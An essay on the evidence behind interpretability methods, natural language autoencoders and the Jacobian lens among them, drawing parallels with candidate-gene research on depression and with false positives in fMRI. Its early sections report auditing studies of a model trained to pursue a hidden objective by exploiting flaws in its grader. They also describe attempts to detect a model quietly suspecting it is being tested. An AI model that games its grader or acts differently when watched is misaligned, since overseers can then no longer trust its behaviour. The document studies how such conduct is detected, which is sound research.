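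Some of the same researchers got a positive result with a method called HypotheSAEs. It takes texts with a measured outcome, such as headlines and their click counts, and uses latents to propose what distinguishes the successful ones. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as competing methods. Smith and colleagues also counted this kind of work among the "signs of life" for autoencoders.

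The reply is persuasive about what a dictionary is for, but there are also simpler baselines for discovery. A researcher can cluster the texts, or give a language model two groups of them and ask how they differ. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to be especially good at exposing accidental correlations and mislabelled data, but found that simple methods without autoencoders gave similar results.

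Auditing is the kind of discovery that safety researchers care about most. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a later study in which AI agents did the auditing. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the misaligned model, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents that explained the objective. The autoencoder may therefore have been an elaborate way to search the training data for incriminating documents. Such a search is useful to a company auditing its own model, but much less useful to an outsider without the training data.

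### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, so their paper is a good test of whether standards had changed. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the study of 113 datasets, was one of the paper's three lead authors.

The method replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. One language model, the verbaliser, reads an activation h and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for reducing

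‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

This formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The researchers first train both models on summaries of texts, so that the verbaliser tends to write sensible English, and add a penalty for drifting too far from that. After further training, the descriptions preserve 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers also ran a practical test on the model with the hidden objective. This model had read invented documents about a University of Oxford study of flaws in the system that graded it, and had learned to exploit those supposed flaws. An AI agent had to discover this using different sets of tools. The agent sometimes succeeded with only natural language autoencoders and the ability to talk to the model, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any combination.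 When the agent could search only the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the invented study almost at once, and natural language autoencoders added nothing.

This comparison had a practical goal, a rival method and a simple baseline that sometimes won, which is much more than the first papers on sparse autoencoders offered. But two choices favoured the new method. The researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept, and versions trained at a later layer produced no mention of the flawed grader. They also changed the scoring rules to credit evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it helps tools that produce it.

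Other parts of the paper lack baselines. The researchers used the method to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work. They gave reasons to prefer the method to asking the model directly and acknowledged that a linear probe might also work, but did not compare the method with either. However, they found that a simpler training method that used less compute was often competitive for building models that answer questions about activations.

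Outside criticism of natural language autoencoders arrived within months, whereas a broad practical comparison came more than a year after *Towards Monosemanticity*. By July 2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) had addressed what a reconstruction score implies about any single claim in a description. In October, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

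In an example from the original paper, the verbaliser might wrongly describe a text about Korean historical records as naming a particular Joseon king. The false claim still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. However, removing false claims on a related subject hurt it more than removing false claims on an unrelated one. Training can therefore favour keeping a false claim that is relevant to the text.

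The original researchers, who studied Claude models, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and reported that the rate grows. They proposed a different training signal to limit the growth. Both findings may be right, since the models differ.

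Bazzani and Mossing (2026), who are connected with Anthropic, ran the most practical follow-up. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, they tested whether descriptions reveal things that a model has picked up but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself.

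Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a stronger model is the better choice for someone who only wants to know the writer's native language. The descriptions are more valuable for finding out what the weaker model has detected, or when no stronger model exists, as when a company audits its best model.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could show why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen thirty multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. A judge had to identify from the descriptions which of Qwen's errors disappeared when the misleading mark was removed. The judge's performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods that read activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript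 at predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the techniques Qwen used in mathematics problems. Proxy and practical performance had also diverged for the old method, but this time researchers noticed within six months.

### The Jacobian lens

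Anthropic introduced another method in 2026, which requires less compute and has a natural baseline in an older technique called the logit lens. With the logit lens, researchers take an activation from the middle of a model and pass it straight to the final step, which turns activations into scores for words. This gives a list of words that the activation seems to favour. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently.

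Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Each entry of J measures how much a tiny change in one number at this layer changes one number at the end of the model, at the same word or any later one. The method averages these effects over a thousand short texts, multiplies an activation by J, and then applies the model's usual final step. The output lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

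One comparison tested the Jacobian lens against the logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output. Each test prompt required an unstated intermediate step with a known answer, such as identifying Mars in order to answer "red". The Jacobian lens ranked the intermediate word higher than the other two lenses did on all six kinds of prompt. On questions that needed several facts, removing its direction for that word also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions did.

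Anthropic gave Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind an advance draft and asked for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda endorses the main claims and reports an attempt with two junior researchers to repeat the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B:

| Kind of prompt | Original advantage over the logit lens | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages | large | replicated |
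| Misspelt words | large | replicated |
| Word association | modest | low scores, but relevant words ranked well |
| Facts in several steps | modest | weak; swapping in the final answer worked better |
| Arithmetic | large | failed |
| Planned rhymes | large | failed |

Nanda thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. The result for facts is more troubling, because a direction for "France" might change the answer only because it resembles the direction for "Paris". Nanda checked the original results for this problem and found it unlikely there, since swapping the intermediate word worked better than swapping the answer. Such an early partial replication by a competitor is a marked improvement on the history of sparse autoencoders, even though Anthropic chose the reviewer.

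There is less evidence on practical use. Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent one of three tools and asked it to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The Jacobian lens did modestly better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders on four of the transcripts. On a transcript about exploiting a reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10, while natural language autoencoders scored 10. However, the researchers took the correct answers from the earlier paper on natural language autoencoders, which strongly favored that method, a limitation they acknowledge.

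One simple proposed detector of whether a model suspects it is being tested measures how strongly the lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. It agreed fairly well with natural language autoencoders (AUC 0.853), though both methods could make the same errors.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests the lens without relying on another interpretability method. Its model produces an observable marker, and the test is whether the lens can be used to predict that marker from activations at the start of the reply. With Anthropic's word list, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A longer list raised the median to 0.717, with scores on individual benchmarks ranging from 0.516 to 0.821. The lens evidently contains some of the information, but how much an auditor can extract depends heavily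 on knowing which words to look for.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced an improved version, the J++ lens, which discards groups of activations that produce poor word lists. It found hidden reasoning steps more reliably than both the original and the R-lens, another recent variant. Finding these steps is a better target than reconstruction error, but the announcement compares lenses only with other lenses, much as the 2024 papers compared autoencoders with other autoencoders.

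## The candidate gene episode in psychiatric genetics

The comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods are recent, and researchers still disagree about what they show. Psychiatric genetics went through a similar episode with a much longer record. From the 1990s, researchers tried to explain depression by studying a few genes they had chosen in advance, and many reported a link. Later tests on hundreds of thousands of people found almost none of the reported effects. Geneticists had warned about the likely errors before the most famous of these studies appeared, but researchers were still publishing new studies of the same kind in 2026.

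### A plausible gene

Depression runs in families, and *The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) cites twin studies in which genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's risk. But twin studies can't identify the genes responsible, and in the 1990s it cost too much to read a person's DNA at many points in the genome. Researchers therefore picked a candidate gene, meaning one whose function seemed relevant, and compared how often one common variant of it occurred in depressed and healthy people.

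The favourite candidate for depression was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. The most widely prescribed antidepressants block this protein, so researchers strongly suspected that its gene was involved, according to *Much Touted “Depression Risk Gene” May Not Add to Risk After All* (2009), a press release from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). The stretch of DNA that controls the gene's activity, known as 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version, and people with the short version make less of the transporter. Both versions are common, and laboratories could easily tell them apart by length, which helped this variant much as free dictionaries later helped sparse autoencoders.

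Researchers proposed that the short version of the gene, which leads people to make less of the transporter, raises the risk of depression. The biological argument for this was looser than it seemed. Drugs that block the transporter relieve depression, so one might expect people who make less of it to be protected. A lifelong shortage may act differently from a drug taken in adulthood, which could explain the discrepancy, but an argument that could explain either a higher or a lower risk is weak evidence for a higher one.

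In 1996 Klaus-Peter Lesch and colleagues reported that, in a sample of 505 people, carriers of the short version scored higher on neuroticism, a personality trait linked to depression. Studies of depression itself gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues offered an explanation. They followed 847 New Zealanders to the age of 26 and found that the short version raised the risk of depression only in people who had been through stressful events or childhood maltreatment, and that two copies raised it more than one. Researchers call this kind of dependence a gene–environment interaction.

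The 2003 paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research* (Dick et al., 2015) describes an exponential rise in such studies, as researchers from many backgrounds routinely added candidate genes to their work. NIMH noted that considerable resources had gone into follow-up studies and that some researchers had proposed selling the public a gene test for depression risk. By 2013, Flint and Kendler's literature search on genetic associations with depression returned over 1,500 results, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes.

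### Rival summaries of the same literature

In 2009, two groups used meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to try to settle whether the short version of the serotonin transporter gene increases the effect of stress on depression. Marcus Munafò and colleagues judged 15 studies similar enough to the original to combine, but could get the necessary data for only five, with 2,999 people. Those five studies did not support the interaction. Neil Risch and colleagues combined 14 studies with 14,250 people and found that stressful events strongly predicted depression, but that the short version had no effect, alone or in combination with stress.

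In 2011 Katja Karg and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 54 studies with 40,749 people. They argued that the earlier meta-analyses had left out most of the evidence, including every study of childhood maltreatment or of stress from a specific illness. Since these studies measured different things, Karg and colleagues combined their p-values instead of their data. They converted each p-value into a score Zᵢ, positive if the short version went with greater sensitivity to stress, and weighted it by the number of people nᵢ:

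Z = Σ nᵢZᵢ / √(Σ nᵢ²)

The combined result was p = 0.00002. The same method gave p = 0.11 when applied only to the studies Risch had used, so the disagreement came from the choice of studies, not the statistical method.

A combined p-value shows that the published results lean in one direction, but not how large the effect is or why they lean. One possible reason is publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. In Karg and colleagues' list of studies, all seven with fewer than 100 people supported the interaction at least partly, while five of the six with more than 2,000 people did not. A commentary in Discover magazine also noted that larger studies were less often positive, and called this a classic warning sign of publication bias.

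Karg and colleagues had calculated that it would take over 700 unpublished negative studies to overturn their result. But such calculations usually assume that the missing studies show no effect on average. If there is no real effect and journals favour studies that point in one direction by chance, the unpublished studies will tend to point in the other, and far fewer of them would be enough to overturn the result.

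Researchers disagreed about which studies had confirmed the original finding. Karg and colleagues classed a study of bullying among 2,017 English children as negative, but Caspi, Moffitt and colleagues had counted it as a confirmation in their 2010 review. That review also counted five studies in which the interaction appeared only in women or girls. Meta-analyses by Christopher Sharpley and colleagues in 2014 and Dorien Bleys and colleagues in 2018 also supported the interaction.

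### Why first reports are nearly always positive

Also in 2011, Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments in psychiatry, published from 2000 to 2009. They found that 96% of the first published tests of an interaction were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts. Failed replications also had larger samples than successful ones.

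Publication bias can produce this gap even if all the studies are equally good. Suppose that a fraction s of all studies come out positive, and that journals publish every positive study but only a fraction q of the negative ones. Then

share of published studies that are positive = s / (s + (1 − s)q)

Suppose 20% of both first reports and replications find a positive result, and all of these are published. A negative first report interests almost nobody, because nobody had proposed the link it failed to find. If only 1 in 100 of these is published, 96% of published first reports are positive. A negative replication is more interesting because it contradicts a known claim. If two thirds of these are published, 27% of published replications are positive. These inputs are invented, and other combinations would fit equally well, but the example shows that published first reports can be 96% positive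 even when 80% of the studies conducted found nothing.

Negative studies can also disappear before anyone writes them up. *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* (2015) points out that researchers can often define the gene variant, the stress and the disorder in several ways within one study. If a team runs ten independent analyses on pure noise, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing data creates further opportunities for chance findings. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?* (2017) reviewed 315 papers on gene–environment interactions and found that about 70% used samples that also appeared in other reports.

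The 27% is higher than the 5% expected by chance if none of the effects were real. Some of the effects may have been real, or selective publication and flexible analysis may have affected the replications too.

### The arithmetic of false positives

In 2005 John Ioannidis used a simple formula to argue that most published research findings could be false. Let R be the number of true hypotheses for every false one among those that researchers test. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a true effect, and α is the probability that it reports an effect where none exists. Then

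share of positives that are true = power × R / (power × R + α)

Suppose researchers test 100 true links and 10,000 false ones, so R is 0.01. With a power of 0.2, they detect 20 of the true links. With the usual threshold of α = 0.05, they also report 500 of the false ones. Only 20 of the 520 positive results, about 4%, are true.

If the researchers use the threshold for genome-wide studies, 5 × 10⁻⁸, and have power of 0.8, they can expect to detect 80 of the 100 true links and 0.0005 false ones, so more than 99.99% of the positives are true. Even if only one tested variant in 10,000 has a true link, about 99.9% of the positives are still true.

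The strict genome-wide threshold requires much larger samples. By a standard approximation, a study with power of 0.2 at the 0.05 threshold needs a sample about 32 times as large to reach power of 0.8 at the genome-wide threshold. With its original sample, it would almost never detect an effect.

Supporters of candidate genes could argue that R was much higher than 0.01 because they had chosen the genes for good biological reasons. If half of all tested links were real, R would be 1, and 80% of positives would be true even with a power of 0.2. This is the strongest argument for the approach, but it requires a power of 0.2, and most studies probably had much less.

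The median sample in Duncan and Keller's review was 345 people. In the largest genome-wide study of depression published by 2018, the variant with the strongest evidence multiplied the odds of depression by only 1.044. A study needs about 34,100 people, half of them depressed, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 0.05 threshold. With 345 people, the chance is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a positive result when there is no effect. A positive result from such a small study therefore multiplies the odds that the link is real by about 1.2.

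Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. In a sample of 345 people, half of them depressed, a common variant reaches p < 0.05 only if it appears to multiply the odds of depression by about 1.35 or more. A reader who sees only the significant results will therefore think the effects are large enough for small studies to find.

*Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* (2020), a review of research on chronic fatigue syndrome, describes a study that tested nine variants of a single gene in 40 patients and 42 healthy people. Four variants passed the 0.05 significance threshold, but none would have passed after a standard correction for nine tests, and none replicated in UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers.

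### Two large tests

The disagreement between the meta-analyses persisted partly because each team chose its studies after the results were known. Culverhouse, Bowes and colleagues (2013) removed much of this freedom with *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression*, which set out the analysis before anyone ran it. They invited every group that had published on the question and had suitable data on at least 300 people, as well as groups with unpublished data. Each group ran the same script on its own records.

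The model was roughly

log odds of depression = a + b·S + c·T + d·S·T

with further terms for sex and age. S is the number of short copies a person has (0, 1 or 2), and T is 1 for people who have experienced stress and 0 for others. The 2003 hypothesis predicts that b is zero and d is positive, meaning that the short version matters only under stress. The interaction's odds ratio is eᵈ, which is 1 if there is no interaction.

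*Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues, 2018) reported the results from 31 datasets and 38,802 people of European ancestry. Being female and having experienced stress both clearly raised the risk of depression, so the data could reveal known effects. None of the planned analyses showed a significant interaction after correction for the number of tests. Two analyses of young adults reached p < 0.05 before correction, but they included only 583 and 1,142 people, and stress appeared to protect against depression in both.

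When Culverhouse and colleagues ran the same analysis script on every study, some data that earlier meta-analyses had counted in favour of the interaction no longer supported it.

| Meta-analysis | Studies or datasets | People | Interaction between the short version and stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munafò, 2009 | 5 | 2,999 | not supported |
| Risch, 2009 | 14 | 14,250 | not supported |
| Karg, 2011 | 54 | 40,749 | supported, p = 0.00002 |
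| Sharpley, 2014 | 81 | about 55,000 | supported, p = 0.0000009 |
| Bleys, 2018 | 51 | 51,449 | supported, odds ratio 1.18 (1.09 to 1.28) |
| Culverhouse, 2018 | 31 | 38,802 | not supported; odds ratio 1.05 (0.91 to 1.21) for childhood maltreatment |

The last two odds ratios come from *The serotonin theory of depression* (2022), a review of reviews. Their ranges overlap, so the data don't exclude a small interaction. But the meta-analyses that supported an interaction relied on published results, which publication bias can distort. Culverhouse and colleagues instead reanalysed the original data, following a fixed plan.

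The second large test covered many more genes. A University of Colorado team led by Richard Border identified 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression (Medical Xpress, *Study debunks 'depression genes' hypotheses*, 2019). For 16 of them, researchers had focused mostly on one variant. The team registered its main analysis in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, mostly from UK Biobank and an international consortium. It tested several definitions of depression and checked whether the genes interacted with childhood trauma, adult trauma or poverty.

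Only one variant, in the gene COMT, passed the team's lenient threshold of 0.05/16, and only for the severity of current symptoms. Each copy changed the severity score by less than 2%. With 16 variants and up to eight measures of depression, one such result could easily be luck. No interaction passed the threshold. When the team considered all the common variants in each gene together, one gene, DRD2, showed an association in the consortium's data but not in UK Biobank. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link with depression than other genes.

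Childhood trauma multiplied the odds of depression by about 1.66 in the same data, while the odds ratio for its interaction with the serotonin transporter variant, 5-HTTLPR, was 0.99. The study was also the first to examine the variant in a large genome-wide dataset. Until then, defenders could fairly say that genome-wide studies had not tested the most famous candidate. Standard equipment doesn't measure 5-HTTLPR directly, so the team inferred each person's version from nearby DNA, with an estimated accuracy of at least about 92%.

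It therefore took about six years to test the 2003 claim if one counts Risch's 2009 meta-analysis, or more than fourteen if one counts only the preregistered collaboration. I would count the meta-analysis, because it could have gone either way and used the original study's definitions. If so, slow testing explains only part of the wasted work. Researchers also continued for a decade after a good test had gone against the claim, because it was easy to argue that the test had included the wrong studies.

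### The defence

Caspi and Moffitt objected mainly that large studies measured stress badly. In their 2010 review, they noted that nearly all the failed replications had used brief questionnaires, while studies with interviews or official records tended to find the interaction. A checklist can't easily distinguish a minor quarrel from a divorce, and people forget events or misdate them. Caspi and Moffitt also criticised the plan for the collaborative meta-analysis, arguing that it excluded small but careful studies and that data on lifetime depression often don't show whether the stress came first.

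This objection is reasonable, because random errors in measuring stress make an interaction harder to detect. But it must also account for how easily the same measures detected the effect of stress itself. Border's team simulated data in which coin flips determined half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports. Even then, a sample as large as theirs would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people had an even chance of detecting. Culverhouse and colleagues separately analyzed studies that had recorded the order of events, and still found no interaction. They also cite a Christchurch study that did not replicate the original result, despite closely matching the original study's measures, sample size and location in New Zealand.

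Defenders also cited animal experiments in which changes to the serotonin transporter altered responses to stress. Those results may well be correct. The transporter can affect how brains respond to stress even if a common variant of its gene has no measurable effect on who becomes depressed. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can find real concepts without being useful for a task.

The large samples consisted almost entirely of people of European ancestry, and the collaboration could not test some kinds of stress, such as financial stress and emotional neglect in childhood. A narrower interaction is still possible, but it would be a different and much less important finding than the one that made the gene famous.

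A better argument for candidate genes is that some of them held up. Alzheimer's disease, unlike depression, has a clear link to individual genes, according to Medical Xpress. One copy of a particular version of the APOE gene roughly triples the risk, and researchers found it by combining biological reasoning with family studies that had pointed to its region of the genome. Genes for alcohol metabolism held up too. Many East Asian people have a version of the ALDH2 gene that produces a poorly working enzyme. When they drink, toxic acetaldehyde accumulates and makes them flush and feel ill, so they are much less likely to become dependent on alcohol.

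In both cases the effect is large enough for a modest sample to detect. For alcohol, the path from the gene to the behaviour is also short. Depression has many more causes, and Risch said in UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009) that the more inputs contribute to a behaviour, the less likely any one is to stand out. Such successes are also specific to the trait. APOE, for example, was one of the 18 genes in Border's study, and its best-known variants had no detectable effect on depression.

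### What ended the dominance of the approach

Warnings alone had little effect. According to *Genetics in psychiatry* (2010), the journal *Nature Genetics* published criteria, including large samples and small p-values, for studies linking genes to traits around 2000. The 2003 paper and the surge of work that followed it came several years later.

Cheap genotyping gave researchers an alternative to guessing which gene mattered. By the late 2000s, a laboratory could use a small chip to measure hundreds of thousands of common variants in one person's DNA. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so measuring some of them captures much of the information about the rest. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests common variants across the whole genome. Its significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is 0.05 divided by a million, to allow for about that many independent tests.

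Flint and Kendler used early GWAS results to re-examine the candidate gene literature. They collected meta-analyses of 26 candidate genes, seven of which had at least one significant result. The average odds ratio in the significant meta-analyses was 1.35, and all the variants were common. The largest GWAS of depression at the time, with 9,240 patients and 9,519 controls, had about a 90% chance of detecting a common variant with an odds ratio of 1.2 or more. If the candidate effects had been real and as large as the meta-analyses reported, GWAS should have detected them, but it did not.

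GWAS had found almost no other genetic associations with depression either. Only one of nine studies claimed a result that passed the strict threshold. That study had started with only 353 patients and 366 controls, and Flint and Kendler thought its result was probably a false positive. They blamed small samples for the lack of findings, since detecting variants with odds ratios of 1.1 or less would take tens of thousands of people. A supporter of candidate genes could have concluded from the same results that GWAS was no better than the old method.

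No single laboratory could recruit that many patients, so researchers pooled their data in consortia. The most important became the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium. In 2018, a combined analysis of 135,458 patients and 344,901 controls identified 44 regions of the genome associated with depression. Another analysis a year later identified 102 associated variants. Pooling also made it harder to publish a chance result from one sample, because many groups had to agree on the analysis and the significance threshold.

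In 2012 John Hewitt, the editor of *Behavior Genetics*, announced that the journal would normally consider a new candidate gene finding only if the paper included an adequately powered direct replication or the finding met genome-wide standards after correction for every test the researchers had run. The journal would also consider well-powered direct replications of earlier findings, whether the results were positive or negative. This policy removed much of the advantage of positive first reports. A workgroup advising NIMH later recommended that research move away from the historic candidate genes.

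The success of GWAS probably mattered more than the rules, though their effects are hard to separate. The *Behavior Genetics* policy applied to only one journal, and authors could submit elsewhere. Border's team found that candidate gene research on depression had not declined in popularity by 2016. Criticism had not given leading geneticists a reason to leave candidate genes, but GWAS did, because it produced results that other groups could replicate.

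### What persisted

*A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) found 141 candidate gene studies of depression published between July 2012 and March 2019, all after the *Behavior Genetics* policy. The studies covered 595 variants in 175 genes and reported significant results for 172 variants, but at least two studies agreed on only 13. In 69% of the studies, the researchers did not report a power calculation. The review cites Border's results but still recommends more research with larger samples to find out whether the reported links are real.

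Some later studies repeated the old design almost unchanged. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between FoxO1, A2M, and TGF-β1, Environmental Factors, and Major Depressive Disorder*, tested three candidate genes and two environmental factors. Alam, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, recruited 400 patients and 232 controls in Pakistan. One of their six variants came from the small GWAS whose result Flint and Kendler had thought was probably false. The paper concludes that none of the variants had a significant association with depression. That may be right, but the paper's statistics can't support it, because it reports p-values below 0.05 for four of the six variants and also prints p-values of 6.554 and 2.377, although a probability can't exceed 1.

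Some researchers still defend the serotonin transporter claim too. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022) combined 22 studies with 27,383 people and reported an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.14. The odds ratio was 1.43 in studies of chronic stress and 1.01 in studies of acute stress. The original claim covered stressful events over five years, many of them acute, so this finding supports only part of it. The difference between chronic and acute stress may be real, but dividing studies into groups also makes a chance difference more likely. A preregistered test in new data would help to decide. *HTR1A, TPH2, and 5-HTTLPR Polymorphisms* (2023), a study of depression during treatment for hepatitis C, cites the conflicting meta-analyses and treats the question as open.

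*Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (Chmiel and Kopańska, June 2026) reviews 27 studies of genes, exercise and depression. Studies of single candidate genes gave mixed results, and interactions typically appeared only in particular groups or settings, such as one sex or people with a history of stress. In studies using polygenic risk scores, which add up the tiny effects of many variants across the genome, exercise was associated with less depression at both high and low genetic risk, with little sign of a strong interaction. The review gives more weight to the polygenic results but still treats candidate gene studies as one of four complementary kinds of evidence.

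Other researchers kept studying candidate genes but adopted the new standards. In *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, Wong, Arathimos and colleagues (2023) tested 15 variants related to a signalling system that affects anxious and depressive behaviour in rodents. They used data from between 85,881 and 386,769 UK Biobank participants, corrected for multiple testing, and checked their method on three variants already linked to depression. They reproduced the known links but found no association for any of the candidates. *Interactions of the CSF3R polymorphism and early stress on future orientation* (2024) discusses the criticisms of candidate genes and uses a genome-wide search to choose which genes to study.

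Researchers sometimes keep using the candidate gene design even when they know the criticisms of it. *Integrating NRG1 and OXT Polymorphisms, Maternal Psychological Vulnerability, and Obstetric–Neonatal Outcomes* (2026), a pilot study, reports on two candidate genes while acknowledging that most positive reports in its tradition came from underpowered studies with flexible analyses, and that large samples do not support the best-known candidates for depression.

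*Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era* (2026) makes a more promising case for studying particular genes to predict how patients respond to psychiatric drugs. It distinguishes this from the early work, in which researchers derived hypotheses from general theories of brain chemistry without robust prior evidence. A gene for an enzyme that breaks down a drug fairly directly affects how much of the drug stays in the blood, much as ALDH2 does for alcohol. The prior odds R are therefore higher, and the effects are probably larger. However, a link between a gene and a drug's blood level does not yet show that testing patients for the gene improves their treatment.

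## The statistical errors of brain imaging and their correction

Like candidate gene research, much brain imaging research used samples that were too small for the effects researchers were looking for. The statistical software that most laboratories shared also had errors. Developers improved the software within about two years of the best-known demonstration of its errors, but small samples remained common for much longer.

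### From a scan to a claim

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow nearby brain activity by a few seconds. To find the parts of the brain that respond to faces, researchers might alternately show people faces and houses while a scanner records an image of the brain about every two seconds. Each image consists of small cubes called voxels. At a resolution of three millimetres, a whole brain contains roughly 50,000 voxels, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*.

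Software then corrects for head movements, warps each brain to fit a common template, and smooths the data by averaging each voxel with its neighbours. For each person and voxel, it estimates how much stronger the signal was for faces than for houses. If the estimates for n people have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic for that voxel is

t = m / (s / √n)

Researchers mark the voxels where t exceeds a threshold and look up which brain region those voxels belong to. In many papers, they also infer from the active region what people were thinking or feeling.

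Errors can enter a brain imaging study at any stage. Head movements and blood vessels can produce signals that look like brain activity. A lenient statistical threshold lets some noise pass as activity, and researchers who process the data in several ways get several chances of a positive result. They can also misinterpret a real response, because one brain region can serve many functions.

### Eight thousand tests and a dead salmon

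Early studies commonly used a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel, which is 50 times stricter than the usual 0.05. If a study runs 8,000 independent tests at this threshold and there is no real effect, it will still produce an average of 8,000 × 0.001 = 8 false positives, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or 99.97%. Some studies test over 100,000 voxels, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* puts the number of false positives in that case at up to 100.

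The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 8,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00000625, and the chance of any false positive in the whole brain, called the familywise error rate, falls to about 5%. The correction also misses more real effects. A study with a 50% chance of detecting an effect at a threshold of 0.001 has only about a 10% chance at the corrected threshold. A more lenient alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels a study reports.

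In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that a standard analysis, run without correction, found voxels that seemed to respond. The experiment was a null test, and researchers later named tests of interpretability methods on random networks after the salmon.

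Corrections existed before the work of Bennett's team, but many researchers did not use them. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, 41% of which reported no formal correction. The strictest corrections discard so many real effects that researchers had an understandable reason to avoid them and found a method based on clusters of voxels attractive.

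### The fault in the cluster formulas

Real responses usually cover several neighbouring voxels, so researchers can use a lenient threshold for single voxels, such as p < 0.01, and then keep only clusters too large to be likely by chance. But noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels, so false positives form clusters too. The common software packages calculated how large these false clusters should get on the assumption that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve and that the noise is equally smooth across the brain.

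Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested these calculations on public scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if each person had followed a schedule of tasks, then compared two randomly drawn groups. Any significant difference was a false positive, because everyone was healthy and no one had done the tasks. They repeated this with different settings in the three most popular software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, for a total of about 1.9 million analyses.

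The familywise error rate should have been 5%, but it reached 60% when the threshold for single voxels was 0.01. With a threshold of 0.001 it was much lower, though usually still above 5%. A popular rule of thumb, which required a single-voxel threshold of 0.001 and a cluster of at least 10 voxels, gave false positives in 50–90% of analyses with nearly all the software tested. Testing voxels separately with a proper correction kept the error rate below 5%, often well below.

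The cluster calculations failed mainly because they assumed that correlations in the noise decline with distance along a bell-shaped curve, while correlations in real noise extend farther. Large false clusters are therefore more common than the calculations predict. A lenient threshold makes the problem worse because it produces larger clusters.

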